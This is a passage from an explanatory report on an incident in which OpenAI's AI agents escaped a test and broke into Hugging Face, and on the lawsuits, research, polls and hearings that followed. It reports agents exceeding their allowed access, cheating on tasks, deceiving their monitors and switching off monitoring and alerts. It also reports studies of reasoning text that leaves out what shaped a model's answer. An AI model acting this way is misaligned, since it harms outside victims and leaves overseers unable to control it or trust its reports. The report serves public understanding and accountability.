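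Neither news report gives an example of the White House changing a finding. But the centre has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice such a change. The arrangement could matter most after an incident with a possible foreign link. Kratsios has already taken a public position on China, and he would be supervising the people best placed to tell the government whether a Chinese operator or an American model was responsible. He might handle this fairly, but people who distrust the administration would have a reason to reject the answer.

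### Why full access would still leave doubt

An investigator with every record from the July break-in could answer many questions about what happened and what OpenAI's staff knew, but would find it harder to establish why the agents acted as they did.

A model's reasoning text can leave out what influenced its answer. In a 2025 experiment, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25 percent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Newer models may disclose more or less, but Anthropic's September tests found a similar gap between what Mythos 5 wrote and what it did.

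The July transcripts may be more candid than most because the agents seemed not to expect the scorer to read their reasoning, though they worried about it reading their actions. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Wijk and colleagues searched for agents manipulating their reasoning text to fool the scorer and found none. The reasoning text can still be incomplete or cryptic, and the investigators sometimes could not work out what a passage meant.

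Investigators can rerun the model instead of relying on its own explanation, but the original conditions are hard to recreate. About 1,200 agents were exchanging messages and using software flaws that JFrog and Hugging Face have since repaired. Nobody could responsibly let the agents attack the real Hugging Face again, so researchers would have to build a copy. The models might recognize the copy and behave differently, as may have happened in Anthropic's tests.

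Chance also played a part. The main message board began with one stuck agent asking for help. Another board had started about five hours earlier but was used much less. In a rerun, the agents might never find each other, or might find each other sooner and do more damage. Researchers could run the test many times and count how often an attack followed. That would be good evidence of how dangerous the model was in that setting, but it would not prove why particular agents attacked on 11 July.

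Training records can also suggest a cause without proving it. OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for getting round obstacles, but wrote only that this "may have contributed" to the model's behaviour in July. To test this properly, OpenAI would have to train another copy of the model without those rewards and put both copies through the same tests. Anthropic went some way towards this by comparing differently trained versions of Mythos 5. An outside investigator would need the developer's training data and a great deal of computing power to run such a test.

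## Can lawsuits establish what caused the harm?

In a civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not, so a court can reach a decision on evidence that would leave a researcher unsure. But the court decides whether a defendant is legally responsible, not why an AI agent did what it did. A judge could rule against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in without deciding whether its models were misaligned.

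### The legal tests

The details vary between US states, but courts draw on similar ideas. The last column of this table is an interpretation, since no court has applied these tests to the break-in.

| Test | What the court asks | The July break-in |
|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | Would the harm have happened without the defendant's conduct? | The agents would not have attacked if OpenAI had not run the test. |
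| Proximate cause | Is the harm closely enough connected to the conduct to make the defendant answer for it? | An attack on an outsider is an obvious risk of a hacking test that isn't sealed off. |
| Foreseeability | Could a reasonable person in the defendant's position have expected this kind of harm? | Staff had seen agents misuse the server weeks earlier. |
| Superseding cause | Did something later and very unexpected take over as the cause? | OpenAI could point to the unknown flaws in the server software. |
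| Product defect | Was a product unsafe because of its design, manufacture or warnings? | This fits poorly, because OpenAI never sold the main model. |
| Public nuisance | Did the defendant unreasonably interfere with a right that the public shares? | California argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on the internet. |

The but-for test gives the wrong answer when two causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither is a but-for cause. California courts therefore ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. In ordinary cases, conduct still counts as a substantial factor only if the harm would not have happened without it.

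Proximate cause limits how far responsibility extends. In the hypothetical hospital incident, a patient whose treatment was delayed because their appointment was deleted might have a good claim. But a patient who went skiing on the free day and broke a leg would not, even though the deleted appointment was a but-for cause of the injury.

Foreseeability concerns the general kind of harm, not its details. A plaintiff would probably succeed on this point by showing that a reasonable company would have expected agents built for hacking to escape and attack somebody. The plaintiff would not have to show that anyone at OpenAI predicted a message board or an attack on Hugging Face.

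A foreseeable event is usually not a superseding cause, even if it is a crime. The hospital could blame the outsider who planted the instruction, but security researchers have warned for years about hidden instructions, so a judge might well decide that the hospital should have prepared for them.

A product-defect claim comes closest to establishing misalignment, because the defect could be the model's tendency to break rules. But a jury could find a defect by comparing the model's behaviour with that of a safer design, without deciding what the model's goal was.

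### Blaming the machine

At least one company has tried to treat an AI system as a separate culprit. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could fly first and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

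California Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

Hart and Honoré observed that people tend to stop tracing causes when they reach a free and deliberate act. This law prevents a company from asking a court to stop tracing causes at its AI agent's actions in the same way.

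The law is narrower than it may sound. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, found no case where the defence had succeeded and noted that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims. Two business groups objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system that bore on causation, foreseeability or other people's fault, but the final law expressly allows such evidence.

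OpenAI can't argue in a California court that its agents were to blame instead of the company. It can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agents did, or that JFrog, whose software had the flaws, was partly at fault. A company that wants to use misalignment as an excuse therefore has to argue that the misalignment was unforeseeable.

### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in. This appears to be the first suit by a US state over the incident, according to a BBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

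In his complaint, California Attorney General Bonta dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, because its culture put growth and speed ahead of safety. Although this is an accusation of carelessness, he brought two claims other than ordinary negligence, which would have required him to prove that OpenAI's carelessness injured a particular victim.

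The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure sandboxes and robust monitoring while breaking its own internal policies. For this allegation, the state would need to show that the promises were likely to mislead people. It would not have to prove what caused the break-in, because the promises could have been false even if no agent had escaped.

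The second claim is public nuisance. The traditional examples are a blocked road or a polluted river, but governments have used the idea much more broadly. California courts held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. In 2021, however, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids because it thought nuisance law was a poor fit for the sale of products.

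OpenAI could argue that a break-in at one company is not an injury to the public. Bonta answers that the danger continues. He points to other systems that OpenAI's agents entered, including foreign government databases with sensitive health information, and to OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. The nuisance claim therefore depends partly on whether OpenAI has fixed the problem since July.

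California wants a court order to end the danger and change how OpenAI operates. It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices and pay $2,500 for each violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

The size of that penalty depends on how a judge counts violations. Counting each of 80 losses of control as a violation would produce a total of $200,000, which is negligible for OpenAI, while counting each of a million misled users would produce $2.5 billion. In an earlier case about pelvic mesh implants, a California judge penalized Johnson & Johnson $1,250 for each misleading communication, and an appeals court upheld about $302 million of the total in 2022. The state therefore has a financial reason to stress what OpenAI told the public, even though the break-in attracts more attention.

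### Foreseeable because the models misbehave

Bonta rejects the rogue AI explanation but relies on much of the evidence that a safety researcher could cite for misalignment. According to his complaint, OpenAI knew that its models behave unpredictably and often take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" to finish their tasks. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes a passage alleging that the models "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the systems that monitor them.

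The complaint also quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". This seems no different in substance from the fears that Bonta calls science fiction.

These positions are compatible. An owner who knows that a dog bites is careless to leave the gate open, and the case against them is stronger if the dog has bitten before. Bonta treats the models' behaviour as a known hazard that OpenAI was wrong not to contain. He objects to the word "rogue" because it suggests that nobody could have expected the attack.

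His argument would be weaker without the misalignment evidence. If the models had always obeyed their instructions until July, OpenAI could say that it had no reason to watch them so closely. Its description of the break-in as misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario" fits that defence. But the same report also found that training had rewarded similar behaviour, which weakens the defence if the state can show that OpenAI should have discovered this sooner.

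The message board in May and the alert in June bear directly on what OpenAI could have foreseen in July. Boone reports that the state also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and switched off monitoring. The disclosure is good evidence of a continuing danger, but it can't show what the company knew three months earlier. Some attacks took place before July but came to light later, so they help show that the harm was foreseeable only if OpenAI knew or should have known about them at the time.

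OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". This could help OpenAI, because what careful competitors do is evidence of what is reasonable, but that evidence isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios then, but the court still held the owner liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

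Pusateri's reply could also hurt OpenAI, because if every major developer had identified the problem before July, it was foreseeable. He may have meant that they identified it later, as Anthropic did when it searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure, and a court would want to know which he meant.

A company's candour can be used against it in this kind of case. Bonta cites almost a decade of OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that the company knew the risk. US evidence rules generally stop a plaintiff from using later repairs to prove earlier carelessness, so OpenAI's new monitoring should not count as proof of it. The rules protect warnings and published findings much less. Lawyers may advise their clients to publish fewer of both, which would make the next incident harder to explain.

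If the state wins, the court might rule that a reasonable company would have expected its agents to try to escape and would have monitored them. The court would then have officially recognised that models misbehave, without establishing whether impossible tasks, training rewards or messages from other agents caused the behaviour.

### A suit by someone who was not hacked

On 29 September, seven weeks before California sued, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) brought a narrower case against OpenAI in the same court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST's main allegation is that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems, or causing others to access them, without permission. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took data and introduced a "computer contaminant",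 a term that covers malicious software.

The computer-crime law allows the owner of the hacked system, Hugging Face, to sue. LASST instead sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff base a claim on a violation of another law if the plaintiff lost money or property as a result. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief officials and the public about the break-in.

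There is some precedent for this. In 2023 the California Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue an insurer under the same law after its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the insurer's policy. But the association had acted to protect its own members and their patients. OpenAI could argue that an organisation which exists to work on AI risks was only doing its usual work.

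The word "knowingly" may be a bigger obstacle. Many of the agents wrote that their actions were out of bounds, but a court would have to decide whether an agent's stated awareness counts as the company's knowledge. Section 1714.46 doesn't settle this, because it only removes one defence. The section also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and OpenAI could point out that its agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST.

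*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) considers whether a company could be liable under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when the intruder is an autonomous agent. The Act mainly covers people who gain access intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the intrusion.

LASST also alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding a truth that one strongly suspects. The decision of 27 June is the best evidence for the allegation, but staff may have misjudged the alert, which would be carelessness rather than wilful blindness.

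LASST wants an injunction rather than damages. Part of it would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. That is already illegal, and courts are often reluctant to issue orders that merely tell a defendant to obey the law. Such an order would still let a judge punish a breach as contempt, but it might do little to prevent another accident, because OpenAI would again say that it had not known. An order that set out how to isolate and monitor agents would be more useful, but a judge would need technical help to write one.

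Pusateri called the suit "completely without merit". Hugging Face would have been a more natural plaintiff, and LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said his group acted because Hugging Face had not. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that in July Clem Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing and for every execution trace, or record of what the agents did. OpenAI had agreed to neither. A lawsuit could have forced OpenAI to produce many of those records, but it would also have let OpenAI's lawyers scrutinize the alert Hugging Face missed.

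Whitmer is also one of the lawyers in a far more ambitious case. On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models and rely heavily on warnings by the companies' executives. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face break-in and lists other incidents, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police.

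The nonprofits are mainly asking the court to prevent future harm, so the cause of any one incident matters less to them. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that anyone could sue to stop an AI disaster before it happened. Courts are used to deciding who must pay for an injury and are wary of making policy for a whole industry.

### When the company blames the user

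Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) includes claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. It describes the death as the "predictable result of deliberate design choices", as quoted by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. Bonta's complaint similarly calls the Hugging Face attack a "predictable result" of OpenAI's culture. In both cases the plaintiffs want the court to look beyond what the model did on the day to the company's earlier decisions.

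OpenAI answered on 25 November 2025 with several defences, including one about causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI said that the chatbot had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. This is an argument that he might have died anyway, or that other causes mattered more.

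OpenAI also claimed that the harm resulted from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*). The company cited terms that barred teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its protections.

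In California, misuse is a complete defence to a product-liability claim only if it was the sole cause of the harm and so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. Otherwise, the jury can reduce the damages to reflect the user's share of the fault. OpenAI's terms could therefore work against it, because forbidding a use suggests that the company foresaw it. OpenAI could reply that a clear rule and repeated advice to seek help were reasonable precautions. The Raines could answer that the company was able to see the conversations and end them.

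OpenAI can't use this defence for the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI itself was the user. But it may have to make a similar argument, blaming a model's unforeseeable behaviour instead of a person's.

The Raine case was still open in March 2026, according to a copy of Wikipedia's *Raine v. OpenAI* article on Kris Yotam's wiki, so no court had yet decided what part ChatGPT played. The Daily Journal (2026) reports that on 13 April Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause another suit, in federal court, over a ChatGPT user's death in favour of similar cases in state courts. He saw "substantial doubt" that the state cases would resolve everything in the federal one. Different courts could therefore reach different conclusions about the same product.

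### Dividing the fault

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows what a court can do when such a dispute reaches a verdict. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

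Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator and admitted he was not watching the road. The plaintiffs agreed he was at fault, but argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found that the car's design was defective, that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly, and that both were legal causes of the harm. The jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla.

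The jury set compensation at $129 million. Tesla's third came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million to punish the company, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

The jurors could divide fault into shares that add up to 100 percent because they were dividing blame. The experiments on AI agents could not do the same for causes. McGee would probably have stopped in time if he had kept his eyes on the road. A design that refused to run on that road, or that forced him to pay attention, might also have prevented the crash. Each failing may therefore have been a but-for cause of the whole accident. The split of 67 and 33 percent is a judgement about how badly each side behaved.

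A jury could divide responsibility for the hospital incident in the same way, among the outsider, the hospital, the harness supplier and the model's developer. It could not assign a share to the model, which is not a legal person and has no money. Where an engineer would blame misalignment, the jury would have to blame a company or a person, probably by finding that the design was defective or the testing was careless.

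### What discovery can bring out

Through discovery, litigants can obtain evidence that a company would never publish. Each side can demand the other's documents, question its staff under oath and ask to inspect its systems. In a suit over the July break-in, lawyers could request the messages that OpenAI's responders exchanged on 27 June and ask the people who wrote them what they had understood. Bonta's office, which considers OpenAI's answers to its subpoenas inadequate, can now ask the judge in its suit to enforce its demands.

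Courts can act quickly. A woman sued OpenAI on 9 April 2026 because she feared her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge gave OpenAI until 17 April to give her lawyers the ex-boyfriend's chat logs.

The Tesla case shows that a single record can matter a great deal and be hard to get. Tesla said for years that it could not find some of the data the car had recorded around the time of the crash. The plaintiffs' experts recovered the data from the car's own computer and found signs that the car had sent Tesla a copy within minutes. Tesla denied hiding it deliberately. The plaintiffs could check Tesla's claim only because they had the wreck, and an outsider in a dispute over an AI agent would rarely have the equivalent.

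Companies also have lawful ways to keep evidence private. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications with lawyers for legal advice, and a related rule protects work done to prepare for a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, so an engineer who saw an alert can't refuse to describe it merely because he later discussed it with a lawyer. But the company's most candid account of what went wrong may be in a protected memo that no one else will see.

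Whether outside experts' reports get this protection depends on why the company wanted them. After hackers stole data from the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to customers who were suing, because the bank would have wanted much the same report even without a lawsuit. CrowdStrike assisted OpenAI's lawyers, and that arrangement could face a similar challenge. A court might protect only some of CrowdStrike's work.

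When training records or a model's weights are trade secrets, a judge will often let the plaintiff's lawyers and experts see them on condition that they show nobody else. The court then gets better evidence, but the public learns little. California's courts require a good reason to seal documents used as the basis for a ruling, though most material from discovery is never filed with the court.

A settlement can end a lawsuit before a court decides what caused the harm. Character.AI, which makes a companion chatbot, was sued in 2024 over a teenager's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes that the judge let most of the family's claims proceed. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle that case and several others without revealing the terms. The families may have been right to accept, since a trial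 is slow and painful and they could have lost. But no jury will decide whether the chatbot's design caused those deaths.

State officials have less reason to accept secrecy because they answer to voters. Their settlements are usually public, but commonly let the company deny wrongdoing. Meta reached a large settlement with states in August 2026, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) suggests that it may have encouraged eight states to bring similar claims against OpenAI in October. If those cases also settle, they could change how chatbots work without establishing what harm, if any, the chatbots caused.

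### How often courts find a cause

Lawsuits rarely produce a public finding of cause. Fewer than one in a hundred civil cases in US federal courts reach a trial. Judges dismiss many of the others or decide them on written filings, and the parties settle a large share. The trial rate includes debt claims and other routine disputes, so a prominent case may be more likely to reach trial, but a company with embarrassing records has a strong incentive to settle. Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement proposal before the Benavides trial and lost four times as much, which gives other companies another reason to settle.

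Trials are also slow. The Benavides verdict came more than six years after the crash. At that pace, a verdict on the Hugging Face break-in would come in late 2032. By then, engineers would have long since replaced the models, and possibly the methods that produced them, and Congress and the public would have settled on their explanations years earlier.

Even then, a jury usually gives answers without reasons. The Benavides jurors answered questions on a form about defects, warnings, legal cause and percentages of fault, but did not have to explain which feature of Autopilot they thought mattered most.

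California's suit could be more informative, because a judge rather than a jury decides Unfair Competition Law cases and must explain the factual and legal basis for the decision in writing if either side asks. If the suit reaches trial, the public might get a detailed ruling on what OpenAI's staff knew, what the company had promised and whether it should have stopped the test in June. But the judge would not need to decide whether the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal answers or to learn how to fool the scorer.

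## Whom does the public blame, and do the parties differ?

Most people will decide whom to blame for an AI incident years before a court rules on it. In experiments, participants put much of the blame on the company that made the AI, and they also blame the AI if it chose to do harm without being ordered to. Republicans and Democrats still hold similar views on AI, but their politicians have begun to disagree about who should have prevented the July incidents.

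### How people divide the blame

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American volunteers an invented story in which an AI hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank. In one version, a malicious user orders the hack, and the developer has released the AI despite tests showing that it could suggest such attacks. In the other, the user only asks the AI to "generate money quickly" and then goes shopping. The AI decides on its own to hack the bank, and the developer has not tested it properly. Each of the 159 participants read one version and rated everyone's blame separately, from 0 to 100.

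| Who is to blame | Average rating when the user ordered the hack | Average rating when the AI chose to hack |
|---|---|---|
| User | 88 | 36 |
| AI | 49 | 68 |
| Developer | 78 | 82 |

Researchers often express such differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Blame on the user differed between the two versions by 1.8 standard deviations, and blame on the AI by about 0.6. Blame on the developer differed by only 0.15, which could easily be chance.

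A developer in this story would therefore gain little sympathy by showing that the cause was misuse rather than misalignment. But both versions described a careless developer, so the experiment can't show how people would judge one that had taken every sensible precaution.

In an earlier experiment, Carro and Lagnado left the developer out of the story. When the AI chose to hack, people gave it a blame rating of 74 and the user 50. Comparing the two experiments suggests that mentioning the developer reduced blame for the user but not clearly for the AI. People seem willing to blame a company and its AI at the same time.

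Participants blamed the AI no more when it hacked the bank because it had begun seeking power for itself than when it had merely chosen a criminal way to meet the user's request. Yet safety researchers care a great deal about this difference between a bad goal and bad means. When the roles were reversed, and a man chose to hack the bank after a vague request from an AI, participants gave him a blame score of 94. They also blamed the AI when it made the same decision, but less than they blamed the man.

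### If the AI can't be at fault

A jury can't assign a share of fault to an AI, so jurors who blame one must assign its share elsewhere. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines where they put it. Its 199 American participants each read two invented cases, such as one in which an AI system deletes a business's data, and first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. About 36 percent gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One participant gave it 65 percent for deleting data "without checking with anyone first".

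The researchers then told all the participants that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user. Much of this was arithmetic, because removing the AI raises everyone else's share if their proportions stay the same. But in about 27 percent of the judgments, the victim or the user gained more than their proportional share. One participant had given the victim 10 percent, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. Without the AI, the victim's share rose to 25 percent and the company's fell to 30.

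This may be a problem for laws like California's, which stop a company from blaming its AI's autonomy. Even without that excuse, jurors might not shift the blame to the company. In a suit over the July break-in, they could put some of it on Hugging Face for missing its own alert.

The evidence is limited because the participants judged alone, whereas real jurors argue with one another. All of them also went through both stages, so some may have changed their answers simply because they had a second chance to think.

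### Does a human-like AI shield the company?

Critics of the word "rogue" worry that it makes an AI sound like a person and so protects its maker from blame. The best direct evidence for this, from *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), is weak.

In one of Joo's experiments, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Some were told that the AI was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar. The others read about an ordinary algorithm. Everyone then divided the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company, the company's AI management team and the government. Tony got 10 percent and the ordinary algorithm got 6 percent. The company got 23 percent from people who read about Tony and 29 percent from the others.

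The company's share fell by 0.34 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. The fall was statistically significant only because Joo used a one-tailed test, which looks for a change only in the predicted direction (p = 0.045). The more common two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

In another of the experiments, 163 people rated each party separately, so blaming the AI more did not force them to blame anyone else less. They again blamed the AI more when it was human-like, but they also blamed the company slightly more (6.0 out of 7 compared with 5.6), though that difference may be chance. The shielding effect might therefore come from making people divide a fixed total of blame. Voters don't have to do this, unlike juries that assign percentages of fault.

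Nguyen, Xu and colleagues also found little connection between blaming an AI and thinking of AI systems as having minds. The correlations were only 0.11 and 0.12, and the true values could be zero.

Reminding people of the humans involved might reduce the blame they place on an AI. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), a study of AI hiring decisions, participants who mentioned the developer or user when explaining their answers blamed the AI less. But they may have mentioned the developer or user because they already blamed that person.

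### Party labels after Hurricane Katrina

None of these experiments gave anyone in the story a political party. In *Attributing Blame* (2008), an experiment about Hurricane Katrina, Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo found that labels can matter a lot. They asked people to rank seven public officials by how much blame each deserved for the deaths and damage in New Orleans. Some participants saw each official's party, some saw each official's job title, and some saw both. The 397 participants were chosen to represent the country's adults and took part online in May 2006, according to START's *Assigning Blame* (2006).

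Party labels led people to blame officials from the other party, but information about the officials' jobs led them to make more principled judgments, based on what each official was supposed to do.

Telling people what officials' jobs were doesn't always reduce partisan bias, though. In *Partisan Bias in Blame Attribution*, Healy, Kuo and Malhotra (2015) ran a similar experiment on the attacks of 11 September 2001. They chose officials who had been appointed by presidents of different parties at different times, so they could truthfully link the same person to either party. The bias was strongest for officials whose jobs were relevant to the failure, perhaps because people need to know who was in charge before they can blame that person unfairly.

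Expert opinion may not correct this either. A London School of Economics blog (LSE, 2014) describes an experiment in which people blamed the rival party for a government failure even when experts disagreed.

Katrina also shows that the parties can divide over how officials responded to a disaster even when few people dispute that it happened. Pew Research Center found at the time that 85 percent of Democrats thought President George W. Bush could have got help to the victims faster, while Republicans, on balance, thought he had done all he could. After an AI incident, the parties could split over the government's performance while agreeing about why the AI acted as it did, or having no opinion on that.

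### What the polls say

No poll published since July appears to have asked Americans what caused the Hugging Face break-in or whom they blame for it. The closest is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. It asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents doing so on their own. Humans were the greater worry for 52 percent of respondents, and AI agents for 33 percent.

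That suggests people think of misuse more readily than misalignment. But the question was about future dangers, and someone who fears criminals most could still accept that nobody ordered the July attack. Many people also fear both misuse and misalignment. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

Where polls give results by party, the differences are small. YouGov (2026) found just before the July incidents that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI, based on a survey of 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August. Neither poll is a good measure of the effect of OpenAI's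 disclosure on 21 July, because YouGov's came before it and many of the Rutgers respondents must have answered before it too.

A later poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, found that 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that few people thought either party was better at handling AI. But 67 percent disapproved of President Trump's handling of it, which is too many people to be Democrats alone, though they could all be Democrats or independents.

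AI companies are poorly placed to convince the public of their own explanations. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and 86 percent wanted AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. Government is not much better placed. Before the July incidents, CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found that Democrats and independents mostly doubted the government would make sure AI was used properly, while Republicans were divided.

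The parties also differ modestly in how much they trust businesses with AI. Gallup (2026) found that only 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, but Republicans were the most trusting group, so Republicans might be a little slower to accept that a company was negligent.

People also know less about AI than they think. In the Rutgers survey, 59 percent said they understood the basics of how AI works. Respondents also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and got 48 percent right on average, about what they would get by guessing. Few could judge whether a model was misaligned or a server was badly configured, so most would have to rely on somebody they trust.

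### Politicians after the July incidents

The White House's first response to the July incidents was limited. Officials said they were following events, while Trump talked of possible controls on AI. In June the administration had announced voluntary government tests of models with advanced hacking abilities, but by early August it had not explained how the tests would work.

Reuters' *Trump's tech ties come under fire after AI agents go rogue* (2026) reported on 6 August that Democrats and some Trump supporters blamed this response on his closeness to the technology industry. Technology companies and executives had given more than $300 million to support his 2024 campaign and MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with him. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave the committee $25 million in 2025. The donations explain the suspicion but don't prove that money affected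 the response, since China is another reason Trump opposes slowing AI development.

The two sides agreed about the industry but not about the president. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, said Trump had been "AWOL", and Representative Greg Casar said he was "asleep at the wheel". Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, complained of a "too cozy" relationship between the companies and White House staff. Amy Kremer, a right-wing organiser, accused the industry of building "a moat around the White House". Democrats blamed Trump for failing to protect the public, while his supporters blamed the companies and his staff. This is close to what Malhotra and Kuo's experiment would predict.

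Officials from both parties have looked into the incident, including California's Democratic attorney general and the Republican attorneys general of Alabama, Montana and Florida. The Federal Trade Commission and a Senate subcommittee have done so too. Alabama and Montana announced their inquiries as investigations of a "data breach", a familiar term that doesn't depend on any theory about AI.

On 30 September, the Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Liu reports that Hawley wanted AI developers to be liable for the damage their systems cause: "if you break it, you pay for it." Under that rule, the dispute over causes would matter much less, because a victim would not have to prove that the model was misaligned or its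 developer careless.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made a narrower proposal that Congress consider strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, when AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face break-in would probably not have qualified.

Other witnesses described different dangers. Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of the agents' larger effort to cheat and hide it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called such incidents "our warning shots" and added, "Next time, we may not be so lucky." Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security company Dragos, was more concerned with people who use AI to attack power and water systems, because AI lets them work faster and with less skill. Senators therefore heard evidence about both misalignment and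 misuse from one panel, which did not have to choose between them.

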